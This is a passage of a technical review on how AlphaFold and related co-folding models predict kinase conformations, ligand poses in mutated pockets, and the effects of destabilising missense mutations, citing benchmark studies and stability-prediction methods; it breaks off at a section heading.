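A kinase's activity depends heavily on three neighbouring residues, aspartate, phenylalanine and glycine, called the DFG motif after their one-letter codes. In the active shape, the aspartate points into the ATP site and binds magnesium ions, which hold ATP's phosphates. The phenylalanine sits in a pocket next to the C-helix, a helix in the upper lobe. In a common inactive shape, called DFG-out, the aspartate swings out of the ATP site and the phenylalanine leaves its pocket. The leukaemia drug imatinib binds in the space this opens.

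The DFG motif is also the start of the activation loop. In an active kinase, this loop stretches out against the lower lobe and helps form the groove where the substrate binds. In an inactive kinase, the loop can block the groove. Faezov and Dunbrack count a structure as active if it passes five tests.

| Test | Why the kinase needs it |
|---|---|
| The DFG phenylalanine is close to the C-helix | The aspartate can reach the magnesium ions |
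| The backbone and side-chain angles around the DFG motif have particular values | The motif can bond with the residues that carry out the reaction |
| A lysine and a glutamate in the upper lobe form a salt bridge shorter than 3.6 Å | The lysine can hold ATP's phosphates |
| A hydrogen bond shorter than 3.6 Å anchors the start of the activation loop | The first part of the loop lies where the substrate needs it |
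| The end of the loop is within 6 Å of the catalytic residues (8 Å in tyrosine kinases) | The groove for the substrate is open |

A kinase structure can have a good ATP pocket and still fail the last test for being active. Most structures of Aurora A in which the DFG motif has its active arrangement fail it because the end of the activation loop is more than 10 Å from the catalytic residues, where it would keep the substrate out. The distance is about 3.6 Å in the active structures.

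Of the 437 human kinase domains that can catalyse phosphorylation, only 155 had an experimental structure in the active shape, while 209 (48%) had an active model in the AlphaFold Database. A kinase model from the database therefore has about an even chance of being in an inactive shape, and its pLDDT does not indicate which shape it has.

### Steering AlphaFold 2 to the active shape

With its normal settings, AlphaFold 2 produced an active model from at least one of its five networks for 281 kinases with the usual templates and 298 without templates. To get active models of the rest, Faezov and Dunbrack changed the templates and the sequence alignment. They used only active structures as templates (278 PDB entries covering 165 kinase domains) and left out any structure of the kinase they were predicting. They also cut the alignment to between 5 and 90 sequences, because AlphaFold 2 tends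 not to use its templates when the alignment contains many sequences. The sequences came from close relatives of the target or from human kinases of the same family.

Each combination of inputs produced active models of between 371 and 421 kinases, and together the combinations covered 435. The team also used some of its active models as templates. For each kinase, the team made about 200 models and chose the one with the highest minimum pLDDT across the activation loop's residues.

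One of the two remaining kinases was the second kinase domain of obscurin, a muscle protein. AlphaFold 2 repeatedly predicted a short helix that blocked the substrate-binding site. Faezov and Dunbrack changed one aspartate to glycine, which most related kinases have at that position, and this helped unfold the helix. So a single substitution can change an AlphaFold 2 model. But they acknowledge that this domain may not be a working kinase, in which case the substitution helped give an inactive protein an active shape.

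They tested the method on the 130 kinases that had an active experimental structure with a complete activation loop. The chosen model's loop was within 1 Å of the experimental one in 80% of cases and within 2 Å in 90%. These are very good results for a flexible loop, although AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of the same structures. The 282 kinases with no active structure may be harder to model. Confidence was poor for the RAF family, where every model had a residue in the loop with a pLDDT below 40. This family includes BRAF, whose activation loop is the site of V600E, a common melanoma mutation.

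The method predicts what a kinase would look like if it were active. It can't show whether a mutant is active, because the researcher has already chosen the active shape. Given the same active templates, a mutant sequence would probably also be predicted in that shape, even if the real protein did not work.

### Misreading a mutation on the wrong shape

The lysine and glutamate that form the salt bridge are about 3 Å apart in ATP-bound structures with the active DFG arrangement, but more than 10 Å apart in most ATP-bound structures without it. A geneticist assessing a glutamate substitution on an inactive model would see no salt bridge to break and might call the variant harmless, although the working enzyme needs that glutamate to position the lysine.

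An active model can mislead in the opposite way, because many cancer mutations work by destabilising the inactive shape. In the inactive shape of EGFR, a kinase that drives cell growth, leucine 858 is buried among other water-avoiding side chains. The lung-cancer mutation L858R replaces it with a large, charged arginine that does not fit, which shifts the balance towards the active shape. In the active shape, residue 858 is on the surface, where an arginine fits easily, so the mutation would look harmless if judged on that model alone. Faezov and Dunbrack expect their models to help interpret activating mutations, but researchers also need the inactive shape for cases like this one.

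Researchers can make the same mistake with experimental structures. One structure of the human kinase SRC passes all five tests, but its activation loop looks different from those of related kinases with a substrate bound. Faezov and Dunbrack say this structure probably can't bind a substrate, yet researchers have often used it to simulate the active protein. A better choice is a structure of chicken SRC, whose kinase domain differs from the human one by only two amino acids.

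Co-folding models could in principle do better, because the user can tell them which molecule is bound. *KinConfBench* (Sun and Head-Gordon, 2026) tested Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix on normal human kinases. It did not test AlphaFold 3, but Protenix is an open reproduction of that model. The models predicted the kinase's shape correctly about 65 to 75% of the time, where a correct prediction had to match the experiment on eight structural labels. Many predictions had the drug in the correct position but the kinase in the wrong shape.

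Making 20 predictions per kinase instead of one helped only a little. For most kinases, nearly all 20 were right or nearly all were wrong, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that the shape is correct. Sun and Head-Gordon also looked at kinases that change shape when a particular ligand binds. Even for complexes in their training data, the models predicted only the ligand-free shape nearly 40% of the time. The models did worse on complexes published later, although each was tested on only 22 to 52 of those.

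### Replacing every residue that touches ATP

These failures concern the shape of the whole kinase. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked the more basic question of whether a co-folding model stops placing a ligand in a pocket that can no longer hold it. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

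Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a kinase that helps control cell division, with ATP bound. Eleven of its residues have side chains within 3.5 Å of ATP, including lysine 33, which forms the salt bridge described above, and aspartate 145 of the DFG motif. Masters and colleagues replaced all eleven at once, in three different ways.

In the first version, all eleven became glycine, which has only a hydrogen atom for a side chain, so ATP lost every side-chain contact. In the second, they all became phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-avoiding rings should fill the pocket. In the third, each residue became one as unlike it as possible in polarity (p) and volume (v), as measured by the Miyata distance:

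d = √[(Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²],

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding difference. Lysine 33, for instance, became glycine (d = 3.54), and aspartate 145 became tryptophan (d = 4.88).

The team then checked the expected outcome with physics-based simulations, which estimate how much of the time ATP would stay in each pocket.

| CDK2 pocket | Where the four models placed ATP | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
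|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | In the right place, with an RMSD from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) | 0.61 |
| All glycine | In the same position, with small shifts in some models | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | Fully inside the pocket in Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, shifted but still close to it in the other two | 0.00 |
| All dissimilar residues | In the original pocket, in much the same position | 0.00 |

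The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because ATP can still contact the backbone and nothing blocks its entry to the pocket. The ratio of bound to unbound probability in the simulations implies that the eleven substitutions weaken ATP binding by only about 0.5 kcal/mol. Predicting that ATP stays in the pocket is therefore defensible.

The predictions for the other two versions are much harder to defend. ATP was never bound in the simulations, and in several of the predicted structures, atoms of the protein and ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible. The simulations could be wrong, since they are calculations rather than measurements, and a real kinase with six new tryptophans around its active site might not fold. But neither possibility would make the predicted complexes right.

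CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they could have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on another kinase, MEK1, this time replacing seven residues and using a complex with an inhibitor that was not in any of the models' training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the normal protein. The other three models placed it correctly there and kept it in nearly the same position in all three altered pockets. This shows that the problem extends beyond complexes in the training data, though that data included many other kinases.

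### The test on 285 complexes

Two kinases are a small sample, so Masters and colleagues applied the same three replacements to CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 protein–ligand complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. With each replacement, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed within 2 Å of the correct position stayed within that distance.

Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the original pose after the pocket was replaced, compared with 78% when the protein was left unchanged. Masters and colleagues found no protein family, ligand property or amount of training data that explained which complexes were affected by the changes.

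These percentages show roughly how much a ligand's predicted position reveals about whether its pocket is intact. Suppose half of a group of pockets are intact and the other half have had all their binding residues replaced. If AlphaFold 3 places the ligand in its usual position, the chance that the pocket is one of the altered ones falls from 50% to between 35% and 40%. If it places the ligand elsewhere, the chance rises to about 70%. The predicted position is therefore only weak evidence, even for the most drastic damage possible.

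Masters and colleagues blame the alignment and templates, which barely change when only a few residues change. The same is true of single variants in AlphaFold 2. According to *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), a University of Basel news article, Lill concluded that the models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before".

The models seem to have learned some chemistry, but they often rely instead on memory of where ligands usually bind. A third or more of the high-confidence poses that had been correct moved after the binding residues were mutated. When the residues in the CDK2 pocket were replaced with dissimilar ones, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of ATP against one of the new tryptophans, a favourable contact that didn't exist in the original protein. Replacing ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups also eventually led AlphaFold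 3 and Boltz-1 to move the ligand partway out of the pocket.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Mac1 study by Kim and colleagues, in which AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly. In a revised version limited to the 489 clearest structures, Chai-1 did about as well, while Boltz-2 placed 53% within 2 Å. A conventional docking program, which fits molecules into a fixed structure using estimated physical energies, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike those in its training data as on more familiar ones, so it had not simply memorised the ligands.

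However, the Mac1 pocket was not new to AlphaFold 3, since hundreds of Mac1 structures with other ligands were already public. AlphaFold 3 can be good at placing a new molecule in a familiar pocket but poor at detecting that the pocket has changed. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it missed the rearrangement of the surrounding protein, as the co-folding models did with kinases.

A confident pose also doesn't mean that the molecule binds. Kim and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3's confidence could separate compounds that bind from those that don't, using compounds that laboratories had already tested on three other proteins. In pairs of one binder and one non-binder, the binder would get the higher confidence 56%, 61% and 46% of the time for the three proteins, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard because a docking program had picked the compounds and most of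 them looked plausible.

### From eleven substitutions to one

Masters and colleagues substituted eleven residues in the pocket, changes so drastic that the ligand clearly ought to leave, at least in two of the three versions. A patient with a missense variant has only one substitution there, and the ligand may well stay. Replacing lysine 33 of CDK2, for example, could stop the reaction while ATP still bound in almost the same place. A model that left ATP where it was would then predict the structure correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from this that the enzyme worked.

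Another of their experiments shows that a small change may have little effect on binding. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose bound in an enzyme's pocket, which removes hydrogen bonds and takes up space. In simulations, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time after one methyl group and 6% after two. Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first. Masters and colleagues count this in its favour, but their own simulations suggest that this was too early. The three models that left the sugar almost in place were closer to the simulated result.

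The 285 complexes don't give an error rate for disease variants, but they make it unwise to treat an unchanged pose as evidence that a variant is harmless. If AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same pose after a whole pocket is removed, there is little reason to expect the pose to change when a harmful mutation alters one residue.

Drug-resistance mutations in kinases allow a more direct test, because many are single substitutions in the ATP pocket and laboratories have measured their effects. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) compared such measurements with predictions by Boltz-2, which has an extra component that predicts a drug's IC50, the concentration needed to halve the enzyme's activity. A rise of 1 in log₁₀(IC50) means that the concentration needed is ten times higher.

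| Mutation | Drug | Measured change in log₁₀(IC50) | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL1 T315I | Dasatinib | +3.33 | +1.80 |
| ABL1 T315I | Ponatinib | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| EGFR C797S, added to T790M | Osimertinib | +2.93 | +1.03 |

Across all the mutations and drugs in the test, the correlation between measured and predicted changes was 0.72. Boltz-2's predictions can therefore reflect the effect of a single residue, although they greatly underestimate the large effects. For example, dasatinib became about 2,100 times less potent against T315I, but Boltz-2 predicted a drop of only about 60 times.

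This success doesn't transfer easily to AlphaFold 3. The potency predictions come from a component that AlphaFold 3 lacks, which was trained on measured potencies, and some of these well-known mutations may have been in that training data. The predicted structures contributed less than one might expect, since Suenaga and Okimoto found that potency errors were no larger when the drug was badly placed. Drug resistance also differs from disease. T315I matters to patients because the kinase still works when the drug no longer binds, so even a perfect prediction of lost drug binding would not show whether the enzyme had lost its function.

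Ngo, Carraway and colleagues (2026), in *BoltzOmics*, used Boltz-2 on single substitutions in or near the drug-binding sites of four proteins, including two heart ion channels and a liver enzyme that breaks down many medicines. The correlation between predicted and measured potency was at best 0.76 for the normal proteins and 0.60 for the mutants. Even 0.60 may overstate how well the model predicts the effects of mutations, because some drugs are much more potent than others against every version of a protein, and a model that ignored the mutation could get a fair correlation from that alone.

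The confidence score, pLDDT, cannot replace a potency prediction. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) used Boltz-1 to model five resistance mutations in the kinase BTK with four drugs. The absolute correlation between pLDDT and measured binding was 0.66 for one drug and 0.03 for another. Neither figure is precise with so few mutations, but a score whose correlation with binding varies this much between drugs is of little use for a new variant.

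Predicted structures without any ligand do no better. *SpliceBind* (2026) applied a score for how well a pocket could bind a drug to 34 clinically known point mutations in 15 kinases. The median change in score was only 0.009, and the score missed seven of nine mutations at the gatekeeper position, the site at the back of the ATP pocket where T315I occurs. The structures came from ESMFold, which works from a single sequence without an alignment, so deep alignments can't be the only reason predicted structures respond so little to a substitution.

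AlphaFold 3 has trouble even telling kinases apart. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* tested whether the program's error estimates could match drug-like molecules to the kinases they bind. Molecules made for one kinase often scored well on others that have a cysteine in a similar place. Some probably do bind several kinases, but the study concluded that AlphaFold 3 is not yet suitable for predicting selectivity. Two kinases usually differ at several positions in the pocket, so a single substitution should be even harder to detect.

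### Adding ATP, metals and other bound molecules

AlphaFold 3 and similar models can place ATP and magnesium ions in the binding site that AlphaFold 2 leaves empty. This makes a kinase model easier to interpret, because a researcher can see that a residue lies next to one of them, and that may be reason enough to suspect a variant there. It is less clear whether adding these molecules makes the predicted protein structure more accurate.

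Masters and colleagues predicted the proteins with altered pockets both with and without the ligand, and in 95% of cases the two backbones differed by less than 1.5 Å. The ligand had little influence on the overall fold, although an average over the whole protein could hide a change in the pocket.

Researchers already include cofactors when they model single substitutions. *Enhancing the Activity of Ribokinase from Thermus sp. 2.9 Through Rational Design* used Boltz-2 to assess three substitutions in the active site of a bacterial enzyme that attaches phosphate to the sugar ribose. Each model contained two copies of the protein, the molecules that take part in the reaction and a potassium ion. The predicted probability of binding was above 0.75 for ribose and ATP in every variant, and the study took this as a sign that the substitutions had not seriously disrupted binding. This is weak support,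 because the results for altered pockets show that co-folding models can keep a ligand in a site that no longer suits it. The predictions also don't show what difference the potassium made, because every model included it.

Even in experimental structures, a bound ATP does not mean that a kinase is active. Faezov and Dunbrack found the active arrangement of the DFG motif in 69% of kinase structures with ATP or a close analog bound, and in 65% of those without. A predicted kinase with ATP and magnesium in place still has to pass the other tests, which Faezov and Dunbrack's free program can run on any model.

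## Mutations that destabilise or unfold a protein

Some mutations destabilise a protein so much that it doesn't fold at all. Buel and Walters tested AlphaFold 2 on three such mutants in their 2022 letter. Stein and Mchaourab repeated the test in *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* (2024) and described the laboratory evidence for each mutant.

The best-known of the three is A1708E, a variant of the DNA-repair protein BRCA1 that is associated with breast cancer. A glutamate replaces alanine 1708 in the protein's BRCT domain. *MoDAFold*, which combines AlphaFold 2 with molecular simulations, explains that the alanine sits in a small hydrophobic pocket between the two halves of the domain. Glutamate is bulkier and charged, so it disrupts both the fold and the domain's binding to its partners. In experiments, protein-cutting enzymes break down the mutant more readily than normal BRCA1.

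The other two mutations affect small domains that bind ubiquitin, a protein the cell attaches to other proteins as a tag. Replacing leucine 198 with alanine (L198A) leaves the UBA domain of Rad23 disordered. Replacing arginine 1117 with alanine (R1117A) disrupts the structure of the MyUb domain in the motor protein myosin VI.

AlphaFold 2 predicted a folded structure similar to the wild type for all three hand-picked mutants. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a mutant can fail to fold even when its predicted structure looks normal.

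### Putting the mutation in every aligned sequence

The nearly unchanged alignment is an obvious possible cause, as *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* also suggests. Stein and Mchaourab tried to overcome this problem by putting the mutant amino acid into every sequence of the alignment. In another version, they put it into the top row alone. They made 50 models for each version and compared them with the same domain in the AlphaFold Database.

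They measured similarity with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1/[1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²],

where L is the number of residues, dᵢ is the distance between a pair of matching α-carbons, and d₀ is a scale that grows with the size of the protein. Two structures with a score above 0.5 usually have the same fold. The score is even less sensitive to local damage than RMSD. If five residues in a protein of 300 each move by 3 Å, the TM-score falls by only about 0.003.

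| Domain and mutation | Wild-type sequence | Mutation in the top row only | Mutation in every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 BRCT, A1708E | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Rad23 UBA, L198A | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Myosin VI MyUb, R1117A | 0.831 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

Stein and Mchaourab conclude that AlphaFold 2 responds to point mutations, and more strongly when they are present throughout the alignment. The BRCA1 and Rad23 shifts in the last column are statistically significant. But with 50 models each of the wild type and the mutant, even a very small shift can be significant, and all the mutant models are still well folded. The myosin VI mutant was even slightly closer to the reference structure than the wild type.

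The disagreement with Buel and Walters is partly about what AlphaFold should be expected to do. Stein and Mchaourab point out that many destabilising mutations hardly change the folded structure, so the damage may show up only in its energy. They adjusted each model with Rosetta, a physics-based modelling package, and computed its energy score. The BRCA1 mutation raised the score by about 10 units, which suggests serious destabilisation. The Rad23 mutation raised it slightly and the myosin VI mutation hardly at all, although both disrupt the real domains.

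The method did better on a large set of mutants of T4 lysozyme, a virus enzyme whose stability laboratories have studied for decades. The energy score and measured ΔΔG ordered the mutants similarly, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.73. Structural differences between the mutant models and the wild-type crystal structure barely correlated with ΔΔG. For 50 variants of the BRCT domain, the energy score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with each variant's performance in a laboratory screen.

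These correlations are useful, but they may depend little on how AlphaFold responds to the mutation. Rosetta can also estimate ΔΔG by swapping a side chain in a wild-type structure, and a mutant model with a nearly unchanged backbone gives Rosetta much the same starting point. AlphaFold 2 responded more clearly to mutations that move a protein into another stable shape, though in one of Stein and Mchaourab's two examples, only one of AlphaFold 2's five networks predicted the full change.

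### Confidence scores before and after a mutation

Even if a mutation hardly changes the predicted coordinates, it might lower the confidence scores by making the fold less plausible. Pak, Markhieva and colleagues tested this in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability* (2023), using 1,154 single mutations with measured ΔΔG in 73 proteins, all shorter than 250 residues. They compared pLDDT before and after each mutation, both at the mutated residue and averaged over the whole protein.

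They also tested 796 single mutants of green fluorescent protein (GFP), a jellyfish protein that glows when correctly folded, so its brightness is a simple measure of whether it still works.

| Change in AlphaFold 2's output | Correlation with ΔΔG | Correlation with GFP brightness |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT of the mutated residue | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average pLDDT of the protein | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Pak and colleagues use a positive ΔΔG for a destabilising mutation, so the negative correlation means confidence tends to fall as the protein loses stability. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Combining the two scores raised the correlation to no more than 0.20.

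It seems more encouraging that the pLDDT of the mutated residue fell in 87% of the destabilising mutations. However, the size of the fall did not indicate how much damage the mutation did, and the 87% figure would help a geneticist only if harmless mutations seldom lowered the score. Part of the fall may also be technical, because the team took the wild-type models from the AlphaFold Database where possible but generated the mutant models itself.

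Pak and colleagues did find a correlation of −0.67 for 29 mutations that replace a small side chain with a much larger one. This makes physical sense, since a large side chain may not fit into a packed core. But they looked at many categories of mutation, so one group of 29 could stand out by chance.

AlphaFold's confidence scores are a worse guide to destabilising mutations than might be expected, given that a protein adopts its native structure because that structure is stable. AlphaFold does give low scores to naturally disordered regions, but these differ from folded regions over long stretches of sequence, and usually in their alignments too. A missense variant changes only one residue in a sequence that otherwise looks like that of a folded protein.

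The pLDDT estimates only how accurate the predicted structure is, so a high score is correct for a mutant that is less stable but still crystallises in the wild-type shape.

A high pLDDT also does not indicate how much stability a protein can lose before it unfolds. Two proteins could both have a pLDDT of 95 but folding stabilities (ΔG) of 5 and 12 kcal/mol. A mutation with a ΔΔG of 6 kcal/mol would leave about 83% of the first protein's molecules unfolded at body temperature, but less than 0.01% of the second's.

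Stein and Mchaourab likewise judged the change in pLDDT at the mutated residue to be of no use for predicting the effect of an individual mutation in T4 lysozyme or the BRCT domain. The change correlated moderately with ΔΔG in T4 lysozyme, but had little or no correlation with how well the BRCT variants worked.

### Stability information inside the network

AlphaFold's final output discards most of what the network has computed, some of which may be relevant to stability. Pak and colleagues doubted that deep learning could make much use of this information soon, because only about 10,000 measurements existed of how mutations change stability (ΔΔG), compared with about 150,000 structures for training AlphaFold. A new experimental method soon eased the shortage by estimating the stability of many thousands of mutants at once from how easily protein-cutting enzymes digest them.

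Ouyang-Zhang, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting a Protein's Stability under a Million Mutations*, used such data on more than 100,000 single and double mutations in 100 very small proteins. Their program, Mutate Everything, runs AlphaFold 2 once on the wild-type sequence and takes a list of numbers for each position from the Evoformer and the structure module. For a mutation at position p to amino acid t, it computes

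z = fₜ(xₚ) + hₜ,

where xₚ is AlphaFold's list of numbers for that position, fₜ is a function learned for the new amino acid, and hₜ is a further set of learned numbers that depends only on that amino acid. A last, simple layer converts z into a predicted ΔΔG. The mutant sequence never goes through AlphaFold, so the program avoids the problem of two nearly identical outputs.

Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tested it on 669 single mutations in 94 proteins, none of which closely resembled the training proteins. They also replaced AlphaFold with other networks to see whether the signal depended on AlphaFold.

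| Source of the numbers for each position | Rank correlation with measured ΔΔG |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, retrained on stability data | 0.56 |
| AlphaFold 2, original weights kept fixed | 0.48 |
| AlphaFold 2's design, without its original training | 0.36 |
| MSA Transformer, trained on alignments but not structures | 0.53 |
| ESM2, trained on single sequences | 0.47 |

AlphaFold's original training helps, since the correlation is much lower without it. Its internal numbers therefore contain information about stability that the pLDDT barely reflects. But MSA Transformer, which was not trained to predict structures, does almost as well. Much of the useful information is therefore probably evolutionary, such as which amino acids a position tolerates.

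The best previous method reached 0.53, and FoldX, a widely used program that estimates energies from a structure, reached 0.27. Mutate Everything was therefore an advance, but its typical error was still about 1.4 kcal/mol, enough to change the predicted ratio of unfolded to folded molecules about ninefold. Its training data included only proteins of fewer than 100 residues, and Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues warn that the program may do worse on larger ones.

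Even a good estimate of stability misses other kinds of harm. In seven proteins with laboratory measurements of traits closely tied to stability, the rank correlation between the stability estimates and the measurements was 0.52. It fell to 0.38 across 87 proteins and a wider range of functions. A simple score based on how often each amino acid appears at that position in the alignment did about as well, at 0.39.

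*AlphaFold2 has been modified to better assess the effects of amino acid point mutations* (Sindeeva and Khamadeev, 2025) describes AFToolkit, a program from the Russian research institute AIRI that changes how AlphaFold 2 runs. Sindeeva and Khamadeev blame much of AlphaFold 2's insensitivity to mutations on recycling, the step in which the program feeds a structure back into itself, because this repeatedly supplies details of the wild type. AFToolkit hides the wild-type side chains at each round and passes AlphaFold's internal numbers to small additional networks trained for particular tasks. They report better predictions of changes in stability and in binding between proteins. As with Mutate Everything, the improvement comes from models trained for the task and does not make ordinary AlphaFold output more reliable.

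AlphaFold may also have learned which parts of a fold are most stable. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, slightly smoothed and shrank the learned weights in more and more of the Evoformer's 48 blocks. The predicted structure of normal ubiquitin unfolded, and its internal contacts broke in the order known from folding experiments. Random changes of the same size produced broken chains instead.

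Mehta's results cover one well-studied protein and include no ΔΔG predictions. Mehta used a small alignment because larger ones made the predicted structure less responsive to the sequence changes. This fits the idea that a deep alignment keeps a mutant's predicted structure in the wild-type shape.

### Replacing up to 70% of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested how heavily a protein must be mutated before AlphaFold 3 stops predicting its original fold. They used 200 proteins, half of them single chains and half complexes of several chains. All the structures were released after the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data, and half of the proteins had no close relative in that data.

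The team replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and finally 70% of the residues in each protein. It chose substitutions meant to be as disruptive as possible, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-avoiding one, and favoured positions near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to lie in the core. Targeting buried residues directly gave almost the same results. The team ran AlphaFold 3 without templates and compared its prediction for each mutant with its prediction for the unmutated protein.

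Single-chain proteins still had an average TM-score above 0.5 after 40% of their residues were replaced, so AlphaFold 3 was usually predicting the original fold. More than 40% of the complexes also kept their predicted fold at this level of substitution. The predicted contacts between chains changed more easily, and about half of the interfaces no longer matched the original prediction after 20% substitution. The single-chain predictions lost the original fold at 70% substitution. Proteins with a relative in the training data were no more resistant to substitution than the others. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold after 10% of their residues were deleted.

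AlphaFold 3's overall confidence fell slowly as the share of substituted residues rose. Its ranking score, which rates a whole prediction, averaged 0.73 at 5% substitution and 0.62 at 20%. Users commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence, so the average prediction would still count as high confidence with a fifth of the protein's residues replaced in a deliberate attempt to disrupt it.

Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident about unmutated single-chain proteins when a similar structure had been available for training (a correlation of 0.39). Sequence similarity made almost no difference. They interpret this as a sign that confidence partly reflects familiarity. That is plausible, but familiar folds may also be easier to predict correctly, which would justify the higher confidence.

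The team also tested 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, placing the substitutions in regions known to be involved in the switch. Below 40% substitution, the predictions still had an average TM-score of 0.63 against the original. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of these proteins switch in response to their surroundings, and deliberately harmful substitutions in those regions could destroy both folds instead of favouring the second.

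The study's main gap is that nobody made the mutant proteins, so their real structures are unknown. A rough calculation suggests that most would not fold. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues put the stability of a typical natural protein at about 5 to 15 kcal/mol. In a protein of 300 residues, 5% substitution means 15 changes. If each change lowered stability by only 1 kcal/mol and the effects simply added up, the protein would lose all of that stability. At 40% substitution, or 120 changes, it is very unlikely that most of the proteins would keep their original fold.

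The alignment also gave AlphaFold 3 strong evidence for the original fold, because the team changed the input sequence but kept the other sequences in the alignment the same. When the team searched for new alignments with the mutant sequences, the predictions changed slightly less than they had with the original alignments. A search with a sequence that still matches the original at 60% of its positions will normally find the same relatives. Natural proteins with sequences that similar nearly always share a fold, so AlphaFold's prediction would be reasonable if evolution had produced the mutants.

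Feldman and colleagues also ran the 100 single-chain proteins through ESMFold, which uses no alignment. Its predictions moved away from the original much sooner, with a steep drop between 20% and 40% substitution. For one protein with 40% of its residues replaced, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. ESMFold also responded more strongly in the fold-switching proteins.

ESMFold's greater sensitivity doesn't make it more accurate. If the real mutant is unfolded, a prediction of a different folded shape is also wrong, and ESMFold's prediction may change only because the program has trouble with unfamiliar sequences. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing the two programs as a consistency check when designing new sequences. The check is of little use for a patient's single substitution, since ESMFold's structures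 also barely changed with single drug-resistance mutations in kinases.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3 cannot measure the structural effects of milder mutations either. For unfolding, this follows fairly directly, because a program that still predicts the original fold after 120 harmful changes will not predict unfolding after one. The TM-score can't be used to test whether AlphaFold 3 predicts small local changes correctly, because such changes barely affect it. A measure of local structure fell faster than the TM-score in their tests, but without experimental structures nobody can tell whether the predicted local changes were correct.

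### Why unfolding cannot appear in the output

AlphaFold has to assign a position to every atom in the input sequence, but an unfolded protein has no fixed structure because its molecules constantly move between a huge number of loose shapes. AlphaFold can at best represent this as a long, loose strand with a low pLDDT, as it often does for naturally disordered regions. Its training did little to make it predict such a strand for a destabilised mutant.

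For many disease variants, an unfolded chain would be the wrong prediction, because most of the mutant molecules are still folded. A single set of coordinates describes one structure, so it can't show the share of unfolded molecules rising from, say, 0.03% to just under 4%.

Whether a cell destroys a mutant protein depends on how often the protein unfolds, how quickly it refolds and whether the cell's quality-control machinery recognises it before it refolds. AlphaFold receives no information about any of these.

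Proteins often begin to aggregate, or clump together, when they partly unfold and expose surfaces that are normally buried. Aggregation also depends on the protein's concentration. A user can ask AlphaFold to model several copies of a chain, but it will return one arrangement of exactly that many copies, whether or not they would meet and stick together in a cell.

A program that generates many structures can at least represent a partly unfolded protein. BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, does this with part of AlphaFold 2. As *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (2026) explains, it passes the output of AlphaFold 2's trained Evoformer to a diffusion module, which generates a varied set of structures for one sequence. If some are folded and others are not, the stability follows from the count:

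ΔG = RT × ln(number folded / number unfolded).

According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, BioEmu was trained on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on stability measurements. Its developers report that it predicts how single mutations affect stability with an error of about 1 kcal/mol, but only for proteins similar to those it was trained on. An error of that size changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded molecules about fivefold.

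Counting unfolded structures also requires a large sample. In a typical run of 1,000 structures, a mutant with just under 4% of its molecules unfolded should produce about 38 unfolded structures, while a wild type with 0.03% unfolded should produce an average of 0.3. Most wild-type runs would therefore contain none, and measuring the difference by direct counting would take many thousands more structures. BioEmu also leaves out most of each side chain, and it can't show aggregation because it models one protein chain at a time.

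## Thousands of paired crystal structures of normal and mutant proteins

Many mutant proteins still fold, and the Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds thousands of their crystal structures alongside those of the normal proteins. Researchers can compare each pair to measure how the mutation changed the structure, then check whether AlphaFold predicts the same change. Mutants that don't fold can't be tested this way because they have no structure to compare with a prediction.

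McBride, Polev and colleagues (2023) make the strongest published case for AlphaFold in *AlphaFold2 Can Predict Single-Mutation Effects*. They compared 3,901 crystal structures with AlphaFold 2 predictions and concluded that, on average, AlphaFold 2 predicts how large a mutation's structural effect is and how far it reaches. In a larger test using AlphaFold 3, *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the mutations that change a structure most.

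### Effective strain

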